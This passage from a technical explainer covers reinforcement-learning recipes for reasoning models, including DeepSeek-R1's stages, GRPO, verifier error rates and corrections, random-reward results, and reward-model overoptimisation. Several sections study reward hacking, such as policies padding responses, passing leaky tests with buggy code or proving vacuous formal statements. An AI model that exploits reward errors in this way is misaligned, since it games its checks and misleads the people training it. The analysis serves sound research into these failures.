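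1. It fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, which produced a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) called Dev1.
2. It ran GRPO on reasoning tasks with program-computed rewards, which produced Dev2.
3. It collected about 800,000 responses, many of them from the second stage's policy, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on them, which produced Dev3.
4. It ran GRPO again with both program-computed and learned rewards, which produced R1.

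The second stage added a reward for using one language, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. A program computes this reward, but it measures a style preference. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept responses from drifting into mixed languages. Maths performance stayed about the same, while coding performance fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the output easier to read.

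GRPO can give this small preference a lot of weight. If four responses are all correct and well formatted, their rewards differ only because of their language shares, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even a gap of 0.01, as it does with near-tied scores from a reward model. With accuracy and format rewards alone, the four rewards would be equal, and the group would affect training only through the KL penalty.

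In the third stage, learned judges helped to select the fine-tuning data. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in total. A program could check many of the responses. For others, DeepSeek gave the question, the reference answer and the response to DeepSeek-V3, its general-purpose chat model, and asked it to classify the response as correct or incorrect. DeepSeek-V3 was acting as a model-based verifier, but its verdicts only filtered the data. The policy was not updated thousands of times to produce responses that DeepSeek-V3 would accept, so it had less opportunity to learn which wrong answers DeepSeek-V3 would miss. Any wrong answers that DeepSeek-V3 did miss could still enter the training data.

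### The helpfulness and safety models

The fourth stage used two reward models. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning prompts. The labels for which response in each pair was better came from DeepSeek-V3 rather than human labellers.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek had already used DeepSeek-V3 as a judge during the model's own training, having it vote on open-ended responses. On RewardBench, which tests how often a judge picks the better of two responses, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0% with a single verdict and 89.6% with a majority vote of six. The best of three GPT-4o versions scored 86.7%. DeepSeek-V3 was about as good a judge as its leading competitors at the time, but with a single verdict it still picked the worse response in roughly one comparison out of eight.

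For R1, DeepSeek took several steps to reduce such errors. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order so that it would not systematically favour whichever came first. DeepSeek averaged the verdicts and discarded pairs whose scores were too close. It also matched the overall lengths of preferred and rejected responses, to keep the reward model from simply learning to favour long answers. The resulting reward model had the same architecture as R1, with an extra layer to output a score. (InstructGPT's reward models, by contrast, were much smaller than its largest policy.)

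DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The model scored each response separately, so the training data didn't need pairs of responses. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary shown to the user, because DeepSeek wanted to avoid interfering with the reasoning. The safety model scored the whole response, since harmful content could also appear in the reasoning.

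The reward depended on the prompt. Maths questions used the accuracy check, while requests for stories used the helpfulness score. GRPO makes this mixture easy because it normalises scores only within each group, so the two rewards do not need a common scale.

DeepSeek limited how long the policy trained on the learned scores because it found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. The fourth stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek included the general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. R1-Zero had trained on program-computed rewards for 10,400 steps. DeepSeek says that scaling up reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks without a reliable reward.

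### What the mixed stage changed

*DeepSeek-R1* reports benchmark results after each training stage. AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard measure how often a language-model judge prefers a model's responses to another model's. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Benchmark | Dev1: first fine-tuning | Dev2: GRPO with program rewards | Dev3: second fine-tuning | R1: GRPO with mixed rewards |
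|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard | 77.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

In the final stage, AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7, while AIME rose by only 1.7. The stage mixed program-computed and learned rewards and also added new prompts, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the learned models. As a rough comparison, the earlier GRPO stage used only program-computed rewards, and AIME rose by 15 points and AlpacaEval by 5.7, while ArenaHard fell by 3.8. Most of the later gain on the two preference benchmarks therefore probably came from the learned rewards and the prompts used with them.

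The gain in coding probably came from something else. The Codeforces rating, which measures performance in programming contests, rose by 283 points in the final stage, more than in either of the two preceding stages, although DeepSeek calls the final stage's improvements in maths and code marginal. The first 1,300 steps used only reasoning tasks with rewards computed by programs, which could explain the higher rating.

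The preference benchmarks may overstate how much better R1 became for users. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the helpfulness pairs using ArenaHard's own judging format, so R1 was trained towards a standard close to the benchmark's. GPT-4 Turbo, a different model, scored the benchmark, but two language models can share biases that people lack. There is some independent evidence from human votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous responses. A week after its release, R1 shared first place there in a ranking that adjusted for style. That ranking covers only the finished model, so we can't use it to tell how much the last training stage contributed.

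### Later recipes

Developers still divide rewards into program-computed and learned ones, but they have changed the judges. Closed laboratories publish little about their reward functions, so the table covers only models with open weights.

| Model | Reinforcement-learning algorithm | Tasks rewarded by a program | Tasks rewarded by a learned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | GRPO | Maths, code and logic, plus response format | None |
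| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | GRPO | Maths, code, science and logic, plus format and language consistency | Helpfulness and safety |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | A group-average method without a value model | Maths, science and logic problems; code tests; instructions with checkable limits, such as length | Subtler instructions, factual support, safety, creative writing and open-ended questions |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | GRPO for specialist models, followed by distillation | "Easy-to-verify" tasks, described only in general terms | "Hard-to-verify" tasks, described only in general terms |

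Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, does not use GRPO, but its algorithm also gets its baseline from a group of responses. For each response, it minimises

$$\left(r_i - \bar r - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the response, and $\tau$ controls how strongly training resists change. At the start of an update, the two policies are the same and the logarithm is zero. The gradient then pushes the response's probability up or down in proportion to $r_i - \bar r$, which is the advantage that Dr. GRPO uses. Like GRPO, the method accepts a score from any source.

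Some of Moonshot's "verifiable" tasks need a learned judge. A program can check whether a response stays under a length limit, but Moonshot used a language model to check whether responses followed instructions that require interpretation, with an extra check for responses that falsely claim to have followed them. Another trained model checked for factual claims that the supplied text didn't support. For creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2 compared its own responses against written criteria, and Moonshot kept updating this judge using results from tasks with checkable answers.

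DeepSeek has also moved towards having the policy act as the judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that simple rule-based verifiers or test cases usually work for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output only a score. It instead used a *generative reward model*, a language model that reasons about a response before scoring it. The judge follows a rubric, a written list of criteria, and DeepSeek also trained its judging ability with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek claims that this gives robust scores and needs few human labels, but its description of the method includes no measurements to support this.

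DeepSeek-V4's recipe also replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, still had. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for areas such as maths and coding, each with its own prompts and rewards. It then combined more than ten of these teachers into one student by *on-policy distillation*. The student writes its own responses, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teachers', by minimising

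$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}),$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th specialist and $w_i$ is its weight. This last stage needs no reward function, because the teachers' probabilities provide the training signal. The rewards affect the final model only through what the specialists learned from them, but the student can still pick up bad habits that a specialist acquired by exploiting its reward.

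## How is a verifiable reward computed, and what do its errors do?

All the recipes in the table above use programs, called verifiers, to reward at least some tasks, and these programs make mistakes too. A *false negative* is a correct response that the verifier rejects, and a *false positive* is a wrong response that it accepts. GRPO computes advantages from mistaken scores in the same way as from correct ones. The damage depends on how often the verifier errs and whether its errors follow a pattern.

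### Checking a maths answer

A maths checker extracts the final answer from the response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. Without the conversion, a program that compares the answers character by character would give a correct response ending in "0.5" a reward of 0 if the reference were "1/2".

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a checker that converts fractions to decimals, and mathematical markup to plain text, before comparing answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a verifier that rejects "12/36" when the reference is "1/3". Their own checker compares numbers and fractions by value. Algebraic answers need symbolic comparison, in which software subtracts one expression from the other and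 tests whether the difference simplifies to zero.

Most errors these checkers make are still false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on maths problems in which at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

A verifier's verdicts can depend heavily on its settings. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. The audit also found that one checker wrongly accepted any answer that was off by one when the reference was at least 10,000. A relative tolerance of 0.01% would have that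 effect, so loosening a comparison to accept more correct answers can also let in wrong ones.

The rewrites were test cases, so those rates don't show how often a checker rejects a policy's own correct answers. The paper on TinyV, a small model that re-checks rejected answers, audited 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The checker had usually rejected these because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

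The 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that are correct. It differs from the false-negative rate, which is the share of *correct* responses that the checker rejects. Suppose a checker accepts 600 of 1,000 responses, all of them correct, and 154 of the 400 it rejects (38.5%) are also correct. The false-negative rate is then 154 out of 754, or about 20%. If the checker accepts only 200 responses, again all correct, then 308 of the 800 it rejects are correct, and the rate is 308 out of 508, or about 61%. The same audit result could therefore come from a fairly good checker or a very bad one, depending on how many responses it accepts.

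### Running code against tests

A code checker runs the policy's program in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that keeps the program from affecting other systems, and compares its output with the expected output for each test. Here false positives are the more common problem, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Suppose the task is to write a function that adds up the primes below $n$, and the tests use $n = 10$ and $n = 20$, with expected outputs of 17 and 77. A function that mistakenly includes $n$ itself passes both tests, because neither 10 nor 20 is prime, but for $n = 19$ it returns 77 instead of 58.

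HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems, had gaps of this kind. According to Gupta and Joshi, expanding its tests 80-fold lowered models' measured pass rates by up to 28.9%. But a larger test suite can also reject correct code. The original tests for MBPP, another set of Python problems, accepted 15.3% of a base model's samples that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of such samples were incorrect.

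Language models often help to build the tests. DeepSeek-V2.5, an earlier model, wrote DeepSeek-R1's test generators for 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, both programming-contest sites. DeepSeek then filtered the tests using known submissions to the same problems. A test is probably faulty if a correct submission fails it, and the suite has a gap if an incorrect submission passes every test. The filter helps, but it misses any gap that none of the known incorrect submissions exposes.

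Without a good filter, model-written tests can be very unreliable. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of coding environments in which a language model wrote repair tests, and 61.9% of the tests were defective, rejecting even the reference solution. A program still computes the reward, but the reward's accuracy depends on the model that wrote the tests.

### Checking proofs and formatting

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that each proof establishes its formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement matches the original problem. Suppose the problem is to prove that every prime greater than 2 is odd, and whoever translates it into Lean writes "less than 2" by mistake. There are no primes less than 2, so the formal statement is trivially true, and a short proof of it would earn the full reward.

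Gupta and Joshi also describe an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. The findings included vacuous statements like the one above, which inflate scores, and unprovable statements, which lower them. Automated translation adds errors too. One system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them had a precision of 84.5%, so roughly one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong.

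Programs that check formatting instructions are usually the simplest. They count words, search for a required phrase, or test whether the response is valid JSON, a standard data format. But the instructions can be ambiguous. "State-of-the-art" is one word if the program splits text only at spaces and four if it also splits at hyphens, so the same response can pass or fail a word limit. Each program also tests only the property it was written for, so a poem can pass a check for fourteen lines and still be bad.

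### What random errors do to the reward

Suppose that a verifier accepts each wrong response with probability $a$ and rejects each correct one with probability $b$, regardless of what the response looks like. A correct response then earns $1-b$ on average, and a wrong one earns $a$. The difference is

$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b.$$

This quantity is Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. It is unrelated to the training objective, which is also written $J$. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.10$, correct responses receive an average reward of 0.90 and wrong ones 0.05, so $J$ is 0.85.

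Wrong responses receive an average reward of $a$, and correct ones receive $a + J$. Subtracting the group's mean removes $a$, so the average advantage is $J$ times what a perfect verifier would have given. For Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean, the expected update keeps its direction and shrinks by 15% when $J$ is 0.85. If $J$ is 0, as when the verifier accepts responses at random, correct and wrong responses receive the same average reward and the updates cancel out over many samples. If $J$ is negative, wrong responses receive more reward on average than correct ones, so training makes wrong responses more likely.

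GRPO complicates this by dividing by the standard deviation. If the policy is correct with probability $p$, the verifier accepts a share $q = a + Jp$ of its responses. In a large group, the average advantages of correct and wrong responses differ by $J/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The table applies this formula to the example with $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.10$.

| Share of responses that are correct | Gap in advantage, perfect verifier | Gap in advantage, noisy verifier | Noisy gap as a share of the perfect one | Share of accepted responses that are wrong |
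|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.93 | 64% | 51% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.70 | 85% | 5% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 2.43 | 53% | 0.3% |

On the hardest prompts, half of the accepted responses are wrong, even though the verifier accepts only 1 in 20 wrong responses. The policy still learns in the right direction, because correct responses get an average advantage of 2.79 and wrong ones get −0.15. On the easiest prompts, false positives hardly matter, but false negatives increase the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by this larger standard deviation leaves the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong responses at about half of what a perfect verifier would give.

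This derivation assumes that the policy cannot change $a$ or $b$. If the verifier accepts a particular kind of wrong response, the policy may learn to produce more of it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which reward then rises while correctness falls. Purely random errors give the policy no such pattern to learn.

### Does J predict what happens in training?

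Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned $J$ into an equation for how accuracy changes under GRPO. In the simplest version, the policy chooses between a correct and a wrong response to one prompt, and its accuracy $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The fraction containing $J$ is the gap in advantage from the table above. One factor of $p(1-p)$ comes from averaging the update over correct and wrong responses, and the other from converting a change in the model's internal score for a response into a change in probability. Both factors are always positive between 0 and 1, so only the sign of $J$ determines whether accuracy rises or falls.

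The equation implies that a policy that solves the prompt at least occasionally will eventually reach full accuracy on it with any verifier whose $J$ is above 0, and that noise affects only how long this takes. With $J = 0.5$, Rad and colleagues estimate that training needs about twice as many steps.

To test these predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program the model wrote against the problem's tests, then randomly flipped some of the verdicts. Each training run lasted 1,410 steps, with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty, and they repeated each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

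| False-positive rate $a$ | False-negative rate $b$ | $J$ | Accuracy after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The sign of $J$ predicted the direction in every case. Accuracy fell almost to zero at $J = -0.1$, a surprisingly large drop for such a small negative value. This may be partly because the training software gave a reward of 0 to responses that exceeded the length limit. As the policy got worse, it may have produced more of these responses, which would have pushed $J$ down further.

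The claim that noise affects only speed is less certain. After 1,410 steps the noisy runs were still behind the clean one, and Rad and colleagues leave open where those runs would have ended up. In their theory, a KL penalty also changes the outcome, because training settles where the penalty balances the push from the reward. A smaller $J$ means a weaker push, so accuracy settles at a lower level, and longer training doesn't close the gap.

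The two runs at $J = 0.3$ show that $J$ alone doesn't determine the speed of learning, because false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their predictions for late training, where the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false negatives but only $1/t$ with them. But those predictions imply that the run with only false positives should have done better, and it did worse. The equation does predict the right order early in training. At an accuracy of 13%, the gap in advantage is 1.55 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if all are false positives, so learning should be more than twice as fast in the first case. The gap is smaller with false positives because they make rewards vary more, and GRPO divides by that variation.

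Flipped verdicts are artificial, but real weak tests can behave similarly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on test suites that accept some wrong programs, and found no sign that false positives became more common during training. Their share shrank in one family and stayed flat in the other two. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged. Still, nearly half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in a few tasks that an audit of the tests could have identified beforehand.

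### Flipping the rewards of whole questions

Lv and colleagues found a much greater tolerance for noise. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO and flipped the rewards for a random share of the questions, so that every correct response to those questions got 0 and every wrong one got 1. With 40% of questions flipped, the policy's best score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. Training collapsed when 50% of questions were flipped.

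These results match what the sign of $J$ predicts. Flipping 40% of verdicts gives $a = b = 0.4$ and $J = 0.2$, and flipping 50% gives $J = 0$. But the small loss at 40% is surprising, since Rad and colleagues lost more than half of the gain at a higher $J$ of 0.3. Lv and colleagues suggest that a wrong response may still contain useful reasoning, so rewarding it does limited harm. To test this, they rewarded 40 phrases associated with reasoning, such as "We know that", instead of checking answers. The policy reached 70.21% on MATH-500, but its score fell after its responses grew long enough to hit the length limit.

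Both results may look more dramatic than they are because the reported starting score is so low. Lv and colleagues report that the model scored about 5% on MATH-500 before training, but *Mirage or Method?* (2025) gives 40.8% for Qwen2.5-7B on the same benchmark. Differences in the prompt and in how the checker extracts answers could explain the gap. If so, much of the rise from 5% to 72% came from learning to present answers in a form the checker accepts, which even a very noisy reward may be able to teach.

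The tolerance also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi note that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at the resulting $J$ of 0.4.

Flipping the rewards for all responses to a question may do less harm than flipping the rewards of individual responses. Lv and colleagues expected the reverse, reasoning that errors on individual responses would only slow training. But in a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One possible reason is that GRPO compares each reward with the group average. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, flipping the whole group gives them all a reward of 1, and every advantage is still zero. If each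 response instead has a 10% chance of being flipped, there is a 57% chance that at least one changes, and the group then usually produces an update based only on noise.

Errors in real verifiers probably fall between these two cases. A checker that can't parse a question's reference answer may reject most correct responses to that question. Gupta and Joshi measured a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures within groups of eight responses, though the question's shared difficulty may explain some of it.

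### Correcting for known error rates

If $a$ and $b$ are known, training can in principle compensate for them. Cai and colleagues propose two methods. The first, *backward correction*, replaces the verifier's score $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{1 - a - b}.$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.10$, an accepted response gets 1.118 and a rejected one gets −0.059. A correct response is accepted 90% of the time, so its average is $0.9 \times 1.118 - 0.1 \times 0.059 = 1$. A wrong response averages 0, so the corrected scores match those of a perfect verifier on average. But as $J$ approaches 0, dividing by it makes individual scores very large, and the updates become erratic.

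The second method, *forward correction*, needs only the false-negative rate $b$. It multiplies the update for each accepted response by $b$ and for each rejected response by $b - 1$, which gives weights of 0.10 and −0.90 in the example. For correct responses, these weights cancel on average, because $0.9 \times 0.10 = 0.1 \times 0.90$. Wrong responses get an average weight of −0.85, or $-J$. The method therefore makes wrong responses less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones.

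Both methods have to bypass GRPO's normalisation. Backward correction replaces rewards of 0 and 1 with two other numbers, but after GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are the same as those from the uncorrected rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the advantages.

In their main test with real errors, they trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with a rule-based maths checker. They estimated $b$ during training by sending a sample of the rejected answers to a small language model. Forward correction raised the average score on six maths benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average rose from 41.1% to 43.1%.

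*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applied a similar correction to learned reward models after estimating their error rates. One of them, AceMath-7B-RM, had a false-positive rate of 2.0% and a false-negative rate of 39.2%, which gives a $J$ of 0.59. With this reward model, correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on GSM8K from 52.52% to 59.21%. Qwen3-0.6B gained only a little over 2 points.

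The reason these corrections help is unclear. Purely random errors shrink the expected update for a prompt but don't change its direction, so multiplying the update by a constant has the same effect as raising the learning rate. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, the corrected runs also omitted the normalisation used in the uncorrected runs, so some of the gain may come from that change. The harm from errors also depends on the training set-up. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, whose experiments did not use clipping, and that restoring clipping recovered about 6 points without any correction.

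*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) adjusts GRPO's advantages for an assumed amount of noise. This method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score over several maths benchmarks from 51.5% to 56.0%. The noise level was a training setting, not a measured error rate, so the gain doesn't show that the method corrected actual verifier errors.

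The correction may be more useful when errors are not purely random. Cai and colleagues tested a simulated verifier that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% in other formats, such as decimals, so $J$ was positive for both, at 0.75 and 0.35. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without correction, but rose to 31.9% with forward correction. A positive $J$ therefore does not guarantee learning if errors depend on the answer's format.

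### When the reference answer is wrong

A checker can work perfectly and still give the wrong reward if the reference answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for HumanEval's reference solutions and 62% for a sample of problems that ask for a database query.

The effect of a wrong reference depends on its value. Suppose the reference for the sum of primes below 20 is mistakenly 5,000. None of the four responses in the running example matches it, so all get a reward of 0 and the group gives GRPO no learning signal. If the reference is 78, response B gets 1, while A and D get 0, and GRPO reinforces counting 1 as a prime. The second mistake is more harmful because it matches an error that the policy already makes.

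In a 2026 experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy over five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Given several attempts at each problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the model it started from. Forward correction didn't help even with the true error rates, because the errors were tied to particular questions. The only remedy that worked was rechecking the references, which also showed that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct.

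*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found less damage with a similar method. For each selected question, it drew 96 responses from the model and used the most common wrong answer as the reference answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems after training with almost all reference answers corrupted. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests they had learned the wrong answers.

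The two findings are compatible, since a model can improve on its starting point and still be well below one trained on correct references. Neither result fits a simple reading of $J$. If every reference is wrong, correct responses always get 0, so $J$ is negative on the training questions and accuracy should collapse. But the theory treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for every prompt. A policy that learns to write out its reasoning and finish with a clear answer may do better on new questions even if it was rewarded for wrong answers.

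### Why did random rewards improve Qwen?

If that explanation is right, some models might improve with rewards that contain no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on a newer test, the 2025 AIME.

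Random rewards have a $J$ of 0, so the updates should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which can upset this balance. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping stops the rise of a rare token's probability at 1.2 times its sampled value. For a token sampled at 0.90, that limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping limits only the token's fall, at 0.72. Random updates may therefore make common tokens slightly more likely on balance, and strengthen whatever the policy already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, and if its answers are more often correct when it does, strengthening this habit would raise accuracy.

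A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, with a reward based on how close each answer was to the correct one. Correct rewards clearly improved the model, while random or deliberately incorrect rewards left it at its starting level or produced small, unstable gains, which the paper attributes to learning the answer format.

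Others point to the strength of the model to explain why random rewards can help. According to Gupta and Joshi, Chen and colleagues found that the bias from clipping was too small to provide a learning signal, and that random rewards could also help models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* found that random rewards helped when a model was already good at the task. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both improved on some easier logic tasks, but neither made meaningful gains on harder ones, and Llama made none on maths.

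Contamination is the most convincing explanation for the size of the gain on MATH-500, because the effect mostly disappears on newer problems. But leaked maths problems cannot explain why Llama improved on logic tasks. The explanations are compatible, since a small bias towards existing habits could bring out memorised answers too. The studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so their results don't settle how much each factor contributes.

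The dispute also affects how to read the evidence on noisy verifiers. If a Qwen model improves on MATH-500, that alone doesn't show its reward was accurate, because random rewards might have produced much of the same gain. A control run with random rewards would help show how much of the gain depends on the reward's accuracy. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

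## Why are learned reward models hacked, and what does a verifier remove?

The formula for $J$ treats a verifier's error rates as fixed, whatever the policy does. But a learned reward model's errors depend on what a response looks like, and training changes what responses look like. Training therefore works as a search for responses that the reward model overrates. An answer check leaves far fewer such responses to find, because it rewards a response only if it ends in the reference answer.

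### How optimisation finds a reward model's errors

Treat a reward model's score as the response's true quality plus an error. A response can score highly because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and reinforcement learning favours both. Suppose that quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If $X$ is the true quality and $Z$ the error, the real share of any gain in score is

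$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

Errors of this kind waste some of the optimisation but never make the policy worse, because a higher score still means higher quality on average. Quality can fall only if the errors change as the policy changes, which happens when the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers in the training data were always better, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length. That is roughly right for ordinary responses, but once the policy writes far longer responses than any in the data, more padding raises the score without improving the answer.

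GRPO can quickly spread a habit like padding. If four responses are equally good but one is padded and scores slightly higher, GRPO magnifies the gap, as it does with any near-tie. If all four were padded equally, the extra reward would cancel when GRPO subtracts the mean. So GRPO stops reinforcing padding once all the responses are equally padded, but by then the habit is established.

### A curve for overoptimisation

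*Overoptimisation* occurs when pushing a reward model's score higher lowers the quality it was meant to measure. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted to measure this without paying for many human judgements, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used 90% of the labels to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, using PPO with no KL penalty, and tracked the gold reward.

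The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. This curve fitted the results:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how fast the gain shrinks. The derivative is zero at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold reward peaks at $\beta d^*$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the curve is as follows.

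| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 0.90 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 0.67 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 16 | 256 | −0.87 |

At a KL divergence of 148, the policy is no better than when it started, and after that it is worse.

With larger reward models, $\beta$ fell steadily while $\alpha$ stayed about the same. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 raises the peak gold reward from 0.90 to 1.55 and moves it from a KL divergence of 20 to 106. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels during training should also help. If training covers the distance in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula gains a term, $\beta d \log k$. With $\beta = 0.2$, retraining once, halfway to $d = 12.2$, would raise the final gold reward from 0 to 1.69. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same after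 retraining and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The extra term may explain why *DeepSeekMath* benefited from retraining its reward model.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward the policy earned at a given distance from its starting point. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

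Switching from PPO to GRPO is unlikely to prevent overoptimisation either. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, without training the policy. Overoptimisation comes from selecting by an imperfect score, and GRPO also selects by score.

The experiment has two main weaknesses. The gold reward was a language model, so the experiment could not show errors that arise when people's labels don't match what they want. Gao and colleagues also expected unfamiliar responses to cause most of the fall, but did not prove it.

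### What later work adds

Later evidence supports the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The formula fitted those results well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well.

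Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

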